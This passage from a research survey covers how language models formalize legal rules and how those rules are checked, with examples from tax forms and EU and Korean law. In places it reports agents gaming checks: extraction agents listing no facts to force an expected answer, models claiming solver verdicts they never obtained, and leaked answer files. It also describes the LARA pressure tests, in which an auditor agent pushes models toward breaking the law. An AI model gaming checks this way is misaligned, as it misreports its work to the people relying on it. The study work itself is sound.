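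Formalization made narrow exceptions too broad. In one example, a manufacturer called SteelForm hires a medical provider to assess its machine operators. The GDPR lets health professionals process health data for occupational medicine, so the provider may record workers' anxiety scores and medication. SteelForm's personnel department wants the same details for planning. The formalization treated the programme as a whole instead of treating each organization separately, so it applied the provider's exception to the employer and produced a false clearance. A citation check would have missed the error because the exception was real.

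The reviewers also found problems with absolute rights, which the law doesn't allow anyone to weigh against other interests. For example, once a person objects to direct marketing, the company must stop using their data for it, however much the company stands to lose. For some other uses of data, the GDPR lets a company continue if it has compelling reasons. A model that copied this exception into the marketing rule would clear a company that ignored the objection.

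Even where the law does allow balancing, the facts an agent extracts can be wrong. In one sample, a customer of an online pharmacy leaves the box for marketing emails unticked. According to the story, marketing isn't necessary for the contract or for any legal duty, but the agent's list of facts for the emails included contract and legal duty as grounds, and the verifiers still accepted it.

Duties that people break by doing nothing are difficult for a different reason. A story mostly describes things that happen, and the program treats anything missing from the list of facts as not established. Suppose someone formalizes a breach of the data-loss rule as "the company told its customers after more than 30 days". If the company never told them, the program would find no breach. The rule has to treat the absence of a notice by day 30 as a breach, and whoever extracts the facts has to record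 that absence.

In a related sample, a company called BrightFit plans to tick its advertising box in advance, make consent harder to withdraw and stop recording which version of the consent text each user saw. The question was whether the new design would be lawful, but the program applied a sound rule to extracted facts that described the old design, with an unticked box and proper records.

Agents also sometimes cheated to reach the expected answer. When the expected answer was "no", the agent that extracted facts could list none, so that the rule's conditions failed. This would pass a purely logical check, because "no" follows from an empty list.

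### Translating a rule back and forth

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a solver instead of an LLM judge to decide whether a rule passes. A model formalizes a rule. A separate call to the model, without access to the original, translates the formalization back into English. Another call formalizes that English version. Call the two formalizations φ and ψ. The solver Z3 searches for a case in which one is true and the other false, which means a case that satisfies

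¬(φ ↔ ψ)

If there is no such case, φ and ψ are logically equivalent. Suppose φ includes the encryption exception, but the English version is unclear and ψ omits the exception. Z3 could then return a case in which a company lost an encrypted laptop and told nobody, which complies with φ but not with ψ.

The researchers tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, between 44.7 and 67.1 percent of rules passed, depending on the model and the subject. For each failure, a model picked which of the three translations had gone wrong first, corrected it and redid the later ones, up to three times. This raised the pass rates to between 78.9 and 85.7 percent. GPT-5.2 nearly always picked the first translation. When Claude made the diagnosis instead, the pass rates for GPT-5.2's rules reached 90.7 percent on traffic and 94.7 percent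 on wildlife.

The increase overstates how much the extracted rules improved. Claude identified the last translation as the source of the error in 55 percent of its diagnoses on traffic and 60 percent on wildlife. Correcting that translation changes ψ but not φ, the rule that someone would actually use, so it removes a false alarm from the check without making the rule more faithful.

In a small test, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's formalizations beside the original rules, without knowing which had passed the check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful. So were 8 of the 11 that had failed, which suggests that many failures are false alarms. The formalizations that passed were faithful more often, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. All four unfaithful formalizations had only minor faults, so the test can't show whether the check catches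 serious ones.

The method's main weakness is that it never compares φ with the source. If the first translation drops the encryption exception, the English version will read "A company that loses customers' personal data must tell them within 30 days", and ψ will lack the exception too, so it will match φ. An invented start date or a reversed exception can go undetected in the same way. If the first translation is wrong, more accurate later translations make the error more likely to pass. The test mainly detects rules that a model cannot translate consistently. Those are often difficult rules, which may be why failing the test is some evidence that a rule was extracted incorrectly.

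Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and add a partial remedy, a small language model that compares the original rule with the English version and flags pairs that seem unrelated or contradictory. It flagged about 16 percent of the rules that had passed, and failing rules 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. Some of these flags are probably wrong, because the model was not built for legal text. But showing a lawyer both English texts would be an easy way to find a missing "unless".

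Twenty-six rules failed under every repair method for at least one combination of model and subject. Many had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on something else. In some, the English version restated an exception as a positive rule, and the last translation then reversed its meaning. Others needed a concept that the fixed vocabulary lacked.

The method also treats each rule as complete, so φ and ψ can agree perfectly even when both omit an exception stated in another section. Any check that compares a rule with a single passage has this limitation.

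### Assumptions that the text leaves out

People can also disagree about whether an extraction preserves the meaning of its source. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of statements based on confidentiality agreements. One clause says that the recipient may use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This seems to bar the recipient from using it for purposes not stated in the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause doesn't say whether it does.

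The researchers relabelled 400 such pairs according to strict logic. In 71 of them, the conclusion had originally been labelled as following from the contract but did not follow under the stricter standard. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a text supported a conclusion or left it open.

A strict checker would therefore reject many readings that lawyers accept, but relaxing it would let through assumptions that nobody has examined. It is better to list each assumption, including any start date chosen for the 30 days, beside the rule so that a lawyer can confirm it before anyone relies on the rule.

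## Checking extracted rules by the decisions they produce

A checker can apply an extracted rule to cases and look at the verdicts instead of comparing the rule with its source. A single case can expose an error that checks of form, quotation and consistency miss, such as the reversed encryption exception in the data-loss rule. That rule would clear a company that lost an unencrypted laptop and told nobody, and anyone who knows the law would notice the mistake.

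For some kinds of cases, such as tax returns, people have already worked out the right answers, and a program can compare the extracted rule's results with them. When there are no such answers, the program can compare two formalizations of the same provision and look for cases where their results differ.

### Testing tax rules against completed returns

A US tax form consists of numbered cells. The taxpayer fills in some of them and calculates the rest from earlier cells, following printed instructions. *Law And Order* describes a system in which a program finds every cell on a form and creates an empty function for each one that needs calculating. A language model then reads the official instructions and writes the functions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The code for 26 federal and state forms ran to more than 10,000 lines.

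The system next runs this code on a few completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program. These returns give the right value for every cell, not just the final tax bill. The system compares the values in order, and when it finds a mismatch, it has the model rewrite only the function for that cell. It repeats this up to 20 times. Checking every cell matters because some values depend on a chain of 30 earlier calculations, and a wrong total wouldn't show where the mistake was.

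For the final test, the researchers froze the code and ran it on returns that the system had not used for repair. The returns came from *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can calculate taxes. The taxpayers are invented, and a conventional tax engine verified the answers. A return counts as correct only if every scored line matches exactly.

The table shows the share of tax year 2025 returns that each model got right. "Without code" means the model calculated the return itself. Every model except Kimi K3 had web search in this condition. "Direct translation" is the code before any repair. In self-debugging, the model sees the results of running its code and may revise any part of the code.

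| Model | Without code (50 returns) | Direct translation (40 returns) | Self-debugging (40 returns) | Cell-by-cell repair (40 returns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not reported | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
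| Qwen 3.6 8B | not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers of returns in the headings are inferred from the percentages, because *Law And Order* gives the size of the test set as 51, which doesn't fit the 2025 scores. The scores without code are all multiples of 2 percent, which fits 50 returns, and the scores with code are multiples of 2.5 percent, which fits 40. GPT-6's rise from 66 to 100 percent therefore seems to be from 33 correct returns out of 50 to 40 out of 40. If the 40 are among the 50, GPT-6 without code got at most 33 of them right, or 82.5 percent, so it still did better with code.

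Code helps partly because it follows the same procedure every time. Bock and colleagues describe a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000. The official tax table puts the tax at $2,792, but Claude Opus 4 calculated it from the tax brackets and got $2,789. But small differences like this explain only some of the errors. Even when the scoring allowed a difference of $5 on each line, GPT-6 without code got only 78 percent of the 2025 returns right.

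Most of GPT-6's improvement came before any repair. Its direct translation already handled 38 of the 40 returns, and self-debugging fixed the other two just as well as cell-by-cell repair did. For both Claude models and Kimi K3, self-debugging did better. The researchers suggest that Claude models may have had training that makes them good at debugging whole programs. Their own results for tax year 2024, which do fit 51 returns, count against this:

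| Model | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 51 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 of 51 | 39 of 51 | 47 of 51 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | 15 of 51 | 37 of 51 | 18 of 51 |

Here cell-by-cell repair beat self-debugging for Claude Opus 5.5 and lost to it for GPT-5.5, the reverse of the 2025 result. GPT-5.5's main problem was the cell that calculates the refund, where an error makes every return with a refund wrong. Self-debugging also left GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with worse code than direct translation, presumably because changes that fixed the returns used for repair broke something else. Only testing on separate returns revealed this. The study is good evidence for writing tax rules as code and testing them on fresh cases, but it doesn't establish which repair method is best.

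### What a perfect score leaves untested

Much of the code in a tax program runs only for certain taxpayers. The repair set had at most two returns per form, which ran about 94 percent of the cells but only 44 percent of the branches, the alternative paths the code takes in different circumstances. In 2024 the 51 test returns ran 98.6 percent of the cells and 73.1 percent of the branches. The remaining branches could contain any mistake without lowering the score. The data-loss rule has the same problem on a small scale, since a test with one unencrypted laptop doesn't check whether the exception works.

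A proof can cover every possible input. The researchers picked 50 cells at random and had Claude Code, a coding agent, compare Claude Opus 5.5's version of each with a reference version. Claude Code proved that 43 pairs were equivalent and found an input on which each of the other seven differed. Six of those differences came from Opus's errors. On the Virginia form, for example, its code looked for a field called "SpouseDOB", but the real label ends in a colon, so the code never found the spouse's date of birth and a couple with one spouse over 65 lost an exemption. Testing a return without an older spouse would not have revealed this error. The seventh error was in the reference version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 when the instructions allow $200,000. The 43 proofs establish only that the two versions match, so they would not catch a mistake made in both.

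It is also unclear how much of the program the test returns cover. *Law And Order* says that accountants prepared them and that they include state returns. Bock and colleagues say that tax software analysts prepared their 2024 set and that it is federal only, and they score only the most important lines of the main form. State forms account for 720 of the 1,019 cells the system generated, so if the set was still federal only, most of the program had no independent test. The reported coverage of 98.6 percent suggests that the researchers used a wider set.

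The test returns were not completely separate from the repair process either. The repair instructions include a detail about the test, which is that the reference code rounds to whole dollars only for returns from TaxCalcBench. This can't explain much of the result. Rounding rarely changes a line by more than $5, and GPT-6's lead over its own unaided calculations is still 22 points when differences of up to $5 are allowed.

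### Why tax forms are a favourable case

Officials have already formalized much of a tax rule by the time it reaches a form. They have turned statutes and regulations into steps that ordinary taxpayers can follow, and they publish each year's changes in one document instead of scattering them across amendments. Almost everything on the form is a number or a choice from a short list, and more than half of the 1,847 cells in the study record what the taxpayer enters. Completed returns provide the right answer for each step. Few other areas of law have anything similar. For example, no official form for the data-loss rule has a line for the date on which the 30 days began.

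Results on Dutch planning law were much weaker. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* used the official decision models behind a government website where people check whether they need a permit. GPT-5.1 received the legal text and a list of the inputs and outputs, and generated a version of each model. For 58 of the models, the study ran the official and generated versions on every combination of inputs, a total of 13,080 cases. The two versions agreed on average in 51 to 53 percent of cases. In the best of five attempts, 19 of the 58 generated models matched the official ones in every case.

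Part of the gap comes from the test, which gives input combinations that could never occur in practice the same weight as ordinary ones. Many of the official models also contain a dummy input that is supposed to always be false. GPT-5.1 ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger language models have since replaced it, so the figures are a poor guide to what current language models can do.

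The study found that a generated model can closely resemble the official one and still produce wrong verdicts. It scored how similar the layouts of the two models were, with 1 for a perfect match. A model of the information that people must submit about wind turbine noise scored 0.85 but agreed with the official verdict in only 30 percent of cases. Another, on permits for alarm systems, scored 0.37 but agreed every time, because the steps it left out did not affect the verdict.

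### Who supplied the known answers

If the person who interprets the law also writes the test answers, a program can score well by repeating that person's misreading. To avoid this, Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, used companies' own statements as the answers. South Korean law gives tax and other benefits to small and medium enterprises, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote a program that applied the legal definition, and it agreed with 89.1 percent of 10,901 such statements from 1,677 companies, covering 2015 to 2023.

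The companies' statements could also test Bae's reading of a disputed provision. Korea changed its size limits in 2015, but companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. Normally, a company that outgrows the limits gets a three-year grace period. The provision bars the protected companies from using this grace period, but doesn't specify whether the bar continues after their protection ends. Bae's program kept the bar in place. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases. The companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 and the other reading in 59.

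This is evidence of how companies applied the provision, but companies can be wrong about their own status, and Bae acknowledges that only a court could decide what the provision means. The result was also sensitive to mistakes in the data. An audit found that the software had misread about 2 percent of the statements, and before Bae corrected them, the two readings were almost level.

Bae then had four language models write the program. In one experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given either a fuller set of provisions or a short fixed list. It scored 2.1 percentage points higher with the fuller set when its results were checked against those of Bae's program, but only 0.6 points higher when they were checked against the companies' statements. Some of this drop is inevitable, because code that follows Bae's reading more closely also copies its mistakes. Even so, the drop is a reason to distrust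 large gains measured against one person's interpretation.

Generated code can also give the right answers for the wrong reason. One program, written from the current law, lacked the provision that protected companies until 2018. It applied the ordinary grace period to them instead, which produced the same status through 2017. Tests on those years would have missed the error, although the provision and the grace period can lead to different verdicts from 2018 onward.

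Testing a model against known answers works only if the model can't see them. Bae discarded a first round of experiments after the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, models that had received no legal text gave the correct revenue limit in every case. After Bae isolated the models from the files, the share fell to 60 percent.

### Two readings of the data-loss rule

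Most provisions have no set of known answers, but comparing two formalizations of the same provision can still test them. Suppose one model's formalization follows the literal wording of the data-loss rule, so a company never has to tell customers about losing encrypted data (reading A). Another model's formalization exempts encrypted data only when the key is safe, because encryption protects nobody if a thief also has the key (reading B).

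Let L mean that the company lost customers' personal data, E that the data were encrypted, and K that someone took the key as well. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the duty to tell customers is:

```
Reading A:         L ∧ ¬E
Reading B:         L ∧ ¬(E ∧ ¬K)
Readings differ:   L ∧ E ∧ K
```

The last line follows from checking the possibilities. Neither reading creates a duty if no data were lost. If data were lost, there are four cases:

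| Data encrypted? | Key taken? | Duty under A | Duty under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A solver can do this search for rules with far too many conditions to write out. Round-trip checking also uses a solver this way, but to compare two versions of a single model's reading. Here the solver would return the only case where the readings disagree, which is when encrypted data is lost and the key is taken. Someone testing the rule on a few ordinary laptops could easily miss that case.

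The pattern is easier to judge as a story. For example, an employee of the hotel chain leaves an encrypted laptop on a train, with the password on a note stuck to the lid, and both disappear. A lawyer doesn't need to read any logic to consider whether the chain must tell its guests.

Both readings resemble real law. An analysis of the California Legislature's *AB 2828* (2016) says that the state's existing duty covers unencrypted data and that the bill would extend it to encrypted data when the key is also compromised. The later text in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022) includes this extension. Comparing formalizations of the old and new law would therefore identify the change. In Europe, *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) cites an example from the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, in which a company doesn't have to report the loss of a well-encrypted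 device if it alone holds the key and has another copy of the data.

### Nine models and ten EU provisions

The comparison was easy because both readings used the same three facts, but formalizations by different models usually divide a provision up differently and use different names. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) presents a method for comparing such formalizations. Nine models each formalized ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the GDPR and the AI Act. Each of the 90 formalizations is a tree of conditions joined by "and" or "or", with a yes-or-no verdict at the top, such as "the practice is prohibited".

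A language model first groups the conditions that express the same legal concept in different trees. Vernie and Grabmair ran three models five times each on three provisions and chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it was the only one to give consistent groupings throughout. Consistent groupings can still be wrong, and the study had no independent measure of whether they were correct.

For each pair of trees, the method then finds the most detailed concepts they share and treats each as a true-or-false fact. Z3 searches for combinations of these facts on which the verdicts differ, and reduces each combination to the smallest set of facts that guarantees a disagreement, whatever else is true. For readings A and B, that set is L, E and K.

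Matching concepts can hide a disagreement. Reading A never mentions the key, so if the matching model treated "encrypted" in A and "encrypted with the key safe" in B as the same concept, the solver would receive one fact instead of two and report that the readings always agree. Vernie and Grabmair calculate each comparison's coverage, the share of the two trees at or above the level where they still have concepts in common. They excluded pairs with coverage below 40 percent, leaving 304 of 360. Of the excluded pairs, 89 percent had appeared equivalent, mainly because so little remained to compare.

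About half of the remaining pairs gave the same verdict in every case, and the others differed on between one and 58,283 patterns of facts. Shared structure barely predicted the number of disagreements, with a rank correlation of +0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formalization can closely resemble another and still decide many cases differently, as the wind turbine model did. A large number of differing patterns doesn't necessarily mean many legal disputes, since one misplaced "or" near the top of a tree can affect thousands of combinations.

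No lawyer could read thousands of patterns, so Vernie and Grabmair grouped them by where in the trees the disagreement began. They kept the simplest pattern from each group, up to 25 per provision, for a total of 148. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a short story ending in a legal question. The researchers didn't separately test whether the stories matched the logic, so a reviewer should check the listed facts before relying on an answer.

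### What a disagreement can mean

One of the stories concerns Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that infer a person's race, religion or political opinions from biometric data such as facial images. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. The police don't use it to label or filter lawfully acquired datasets.

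The formalizations from Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited the system, while those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed it. The four that allowed it treated the words about law enforcement as a separate exception, whereas the four that prohibited it also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. The ninth formalization, from DeepSeek-V3.2, did not contain this choice.

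Vernie and Grabmair take no side, and note that the structure of the exception is also disputed outside their study. They report that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil society groups argue for a narrower reading. On that description, neither side seems to exempt everything the police do, so the four models that allowed the system may have less support than an even split suggests. Either way, the split shows a lawyer which clause to examine. A compliance system built on only one of the eight formalizations would return a verdict with no sign that the clause was in doubt.

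Other disagreements come from plain mistakes. An EU directive on consumer contracts protects people from unfair terms they did not individually negotiate. If a business claims that a standard term was negotiated, the business has to prove that claim. In another story, during a sign-up meeting, a gym manager makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer, Maria, has no chance to change the clause, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it.

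Kimi K2.5 counted a term as not negotiated only if the business had drafted it in advance and also failed to prove negotiation. Because the manager improvised the clause, Kimi's formalization wrongly cleared it as not unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treated either condition as enough. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's version was wrong, because the rule about proof exists to protect consumers and doesn't add a requirement for them to meet. Kimi was outvoted two to one, but the vote could not have established that its version was wrong, because a majority can also be mistaken. The vote on Article 5 was tied.

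Both formalizations of the same provision contain an error that the comparison could not find. The directive states that a term drafted in advance, which the consumer therefore could not influence, always counts as not negotiated. GLM and Kimi both made this example part of the definition, although a term can fail to be negotiated in other ways. Because they made the same mistake, no case could make their decisions differ on that point. Vernie and Grabmair noticed it only by reading the formalizations against the law.

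Readings A and B of the data-loss rule could also share a gap. Suppose a regulator applied the European Data Protection Board's approach and excused a company only if it still had another copy of the data. Both readings would clear a company that lost its only copy on an encrypted laptop and kept the key safe. The solver would find no difference between them in that case, because neither reading has a condition about whether another copy exists.

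## How errors in extracted rules reach compliance decisions

An error in an extracted rule changes the verdict only in cases that the faulty rule and the real one treat differently. For example, if the extraction drops an exception for encrypted data, a company that lost an unencrypted laptop still gets the same verdict. The type of error determines which verdicts are wrong and in which direction.

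### What each error does to the data-loss rule

*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the small errors that models make when reading long regulations into five types: a wrong threshold, a wrong unit, a wrong scope, a weaker or stronger obligation, and a lost or altered condition. A rule with any of these errors still sounds plausible. The table shows each type in the data-loss rule, along with some larger errors.

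| Error | Faulty extraction | Effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | No mention of encryption | False alarm about every company that lost encrypted data and told nobody |
| Invented exception | "...unless the data were encrypted or someone returned them" | False clearance if a stranger returns an unencrypted laptop after a month |
| Missed duty | No rule at all | False clearance for every company that should have told its customers |
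| Obligation read as permission | "A company ... may tell them" | The same false clearances, because nobody can break a permission by staying silent |
| Wrong threshold | "within 60 days" | False clearance for notices sent on days 31 to 60 |
| Wrong unit | "within 30 working days" | False clearance for notices sent up to about 12 days late |
| Scope too narrow | "customers' financial data" | False clearance for lost passport numbers |

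These directions apply to duties, and they can reverse for permissions. Suppose a provision lets companies delay the notice during a police investigation, except when customers are in immediate danger. If the extracted rule omits this exception, the compliance check will wrongly clear a company that delayed the notice while its customers were in immediate danger.

A wrong definition affects every rule that uses the term, and it can cause a false clearance under one rule and a false violation under another. If the extracted definition of "personal data" leaves out passport numbers, the hotel chain appears to have no duty to tell its guests. If another rule requires companies to publish their records except for personal data, a company that rightly withheld passport numbers would appear to have broken it.

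Missed duties are also the hardest errors to catch later. In the access-control system that Habib and colleagues tested, the model's most common error was failing to record a permission or duty as a rule, so the LLM judge had no rule to assess.

### Multiplying the error rates

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose a system finds the right provision 89 percent of the time, which is STARA's corrected recall in the unemployment insurance test. It then states the norm faithfully 90 percent of the time, gets the facts right 95 percent of the time and applies the norm correctly 95 percent of the time. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the others, the chance that all four go right is:

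```
0.89 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.72
```

More than a quarter of cases would contain an error, even though no single step looks bad. Perfecting the search would raise the share of error-free cases to 81 percent, compared with only 76 percent for perfecting the last step.

The numbers fall faster when many duties apply. If a company has 20 duties and the system finds each with probability 0.89, the chance that it finds them all is:

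```
0.89^20 ≈ 0.10
```

To have a 90 percent chance of finding all 20, the system would need to find each one about 99.5 percent of the time. Errors compound in the same way on tax forms, so a program can get nearly every cell right and still get many whole returns wrong.

However, the verdict can be correct even when the list is incomplete. A missing duty doesn't change the verdict if the company broke none of the 20 duties. If it broke exactly one, the system wrongly clears it only when that duty is missing, which happens 11 percent of the time.

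### Errors that occur together and errors that cancel

Errors in different steps are probably not independent, because a sentence with several nested exceptions is likely to be harder than average both to extract and to apply. Errors then cluster in the same cases, leaving more cases without any. However the errors are distributed, the chance that all four steps succeed is between 69 percent (100 minus all four error rates) and 89 percent (the success rate of the weakest step). For the 20 duties, the range is zero to 89 percent. A system would reach 89 percent if it always either found the right chapter and everything in it or missed the chapter altogether.

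Correlated errors do more damage when one step is supposed to check another. Suppose a model misstates 10 percent of rules, and a checker misjudges 10 percent of the rules it reads. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, 1 percent of all rules will be both wrong and undetected. If the checker misreads the same phrases as the model, the figure could be as high as 10 percent.

*From Prompt to Variable* (2026) gives an example from a companion study of loan covenants, the conditions that lenders impose on borrowers. Four language models searched company filings for numerical thresholds. In a sample of 220 filings where all four had recorded no threshold, a later reading of the full text found thresholds in 16. All 16 omissions came from a processing rule that the models shared, so their agreement was little better evidence than one model's result.

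Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a hotel chain lost a laptop on 1 March, had 30 days to send letters about it, and sent them on 9 April. A court would count the 30 days from the loss, but the extracted rule counts them from the day the chain noticed. If the system also mixes up the two dates and records that the chain noticed on 1 March, it will calculate a deadline of 31 March and correctly conclude that the letters were late. The rule is still wrong, however, and may wrongly clear another company whose dates the system records correctly.

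With only two possible verdicts, a case with an error often still ends in the right one by luck. If that happened in half of the 28 percent of cases with an error, the system would reach the right verdict in 86 percent of all cases. A test that counts only verdicts can therefore make the extracted rules look more accurate than they are.

### Correct answers that don't come from the logic

*Know Your Limits* measured the difference between reaching the right answer and deriving it from the stated rules. Wang and colleagues used 610 pairs of statements based on confidentiality agreements. Each pair has a premise P, taken from a contract, and a hypothesis H. The task is to decide whether H follows from P, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is neutral:

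```
H follows from P:   P ∧ ¬H is impossible
H contradicts P:    P ∧ H is impossible
Neutral:            both are possible
```

Relabelling 400 pairs by these strict definitions changed 109 labels, 89 of them from a definite answer to neutral. Rewriting some of the hypotheses so that a definite answer did follow then brought the total to 610.

The two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the labels, which gives a kappa of 0.63 after correction for chance. A logician decided the labels they disagreed on.

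Five models answered using four methods. In two, they answered directly, either using the annotators' guidelines or after being told to work through the steps of a formalization. In the other two, they translated the pair into logic, then either judged the result themselves or had the solver Z3 judge it. The table shows accuracy for each method.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with steps | Model judges the logic | Solver judges the logic |
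|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always answering "neutral" would score 48 percent. Letting the model judge the logic was the most accurate method for three of the five models, and asking for a direct answer was slightly more accurate for the other two.

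When models answered directly, they wrongly decided that a neutral hypothesis followed from the contract in 12 to 30 percent of all examples, compared with 1 to 13 percent with the solver. The solver more often made the reverse mistake of calling a hypothesis neutral when it did follow, in 5 to 27 percent of examples.

If a language model is asked whether the data-loss rule required the hotel chain to write to its guests, it will probably answer yes. That answer relies on two assumptions common in the model's training text: that hotel guests are customers and that passport numbers are personal data. A solver uses only the statements it receives. Without a statement that passport numbers are personal data, the solver can find a possible case in which they are not, so the duty doesn't follow. Someone using a compliance system may then treat "no breach proved" as "no breach" and wrongly clear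 the chain.

The solver can still use invented assumptions, because a model writes the formulas. For example, one contract clause required each party to return materials on request. The model's translation added permissions and continuing duties that were not in the clause, and the solver would have treated them as part of the contract.

The more accurate method was often less faithful to the logic. Wang and colleagues asked the models to classify each pair by running the solver on the formulas. The models often reported that a hypothesis followed or was contradicted when the solver, given the same formulas, returned neutral. The researchers call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen. Excluding the invalid formulas lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6 percent. A model could reach the expected answer from its ordinary reading of the contract,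 which raised its score. But labeling such an answer "formally checked" would mislead a lawyer. The rates don't distinguish models that ignored the formulas from models that tried to follow them and made mistakes.

Some of the solver's low scores come from broken code rather than caution. The researchers counted unusable programs as wrong answers, and these made up 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's output and 6.1 percent of GPT-OSS's. Among GPT-OSS's usable programs, the solver was right about 64 percent of the time, close to the model's accuracy when it judged the logic itself.

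The figures for Claude conflict. The paper's breakdown of the solver's errors adds up to about 12 percent of examples, but the solver's accuracy score implies an error rate of 25.5 percent. If the breakdown is right, the solver was more accurate than Claude's own judgment, at 88 percent compared with 83. The label counts also add up to 500 instead of 610.

Some labels are debatable too. One contract covers everything a party discloses, in any form, yet Wang and colleagues label as neutral the hypothesis that this may include spoken information. Most lawyers would probably say it follows. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. The evidence that models report solver results they did not obtain is stronger, because it compares their answers with the solver's rather than with the labels.

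### A wrong rule and a right rule not followed

A compliance system can wrongly clear an action because the extracted rule was faulty or because the system failed to follow a correct one. Correcting a faulty rule fixes every later case that depends on it, but doesn't stop the system from failing to follow rules that were extracted correctly.

Models sometimes misapply the right rule. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake gave models complete rules with exceptions nested three deep, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 questions correctly under an invented law on spacecraft certification. The researchers repeated the seven failed questions ten times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. Every error rejected someone who was eligible. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption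 separately reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, so accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent.

By April, most of these errors had disappeared without any announced change to the model. This improved accuracy, but it is a problem for anyone who had certified a system based on the March results. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine. The engine's perfect score on their own 225 questions is weak evidence because the reference answers come from the same formal rules that the engine runs.

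In other cases a system has the rule and breaks it because someone told it to. Aithos, a foundation that studies AI decision-making, built a test called LARA to measure this.

### The LARA tests of agents under EU law

LARA puts a language model in a simulated business with tools such as email, calendars and customer records. Each of its ten scenarios concerns one provision of EU law. Four of the provisions are GDPR rules on transparency, data minimization, purpose limitation and lawful processing. The other six are AI Act rules on exploiting vulnerable people, inferring emotions, social scoring, concealing that the user is dealing with an AI, subliminal manipulation and human oversight. In one scenario, an elderly customer worries about routine notifications from a device, and the model has instructions to sell upgrades to everyone.

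The scenarios are designed so that the agent can't achieve its goal without breaking the law, and it passes only by refusing. Another AI agent, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tool results. It steers the conversation towards a violation and can read the tested model's internal reasoning to find ways around its resistance. The pass rates therefore compare how well models resist pressure but don't estimate how often agents break the law in ordinary use.

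GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged whether the whole conversation passed or failed, given the text of the law. Human reviewers, including lawyers, then corrected the verdicts. They agreed with the models 96.7 percent of the time.

Aithos published its first results, covering 12 models and more than 3,000 runs, in May 2026. According to Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*, pass rates ranged from 7 to 54 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and Mistral's model, the only European one, passed 12 percent of the time. *Researchers find all big-name bots bomb EU compliance tests* lists Kimi K2.6 as the lowest scorer. Every model failed every run of the scenarios about the elderly customer and about inferring emotions at work. In another scenario, a financial company told its assistant never to disclose its data partnerships. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned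 the instruction in every run but still obeyed it in 8 percent of them.

The legal readings behind these verdicts need checking as well. In the emotion scenario, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace communications. The AI Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, such as faces or voices. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't use that term, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers written messages. If the ban doesn't cover them, the 100 percent failure rate in this scenario consists of false alarms.

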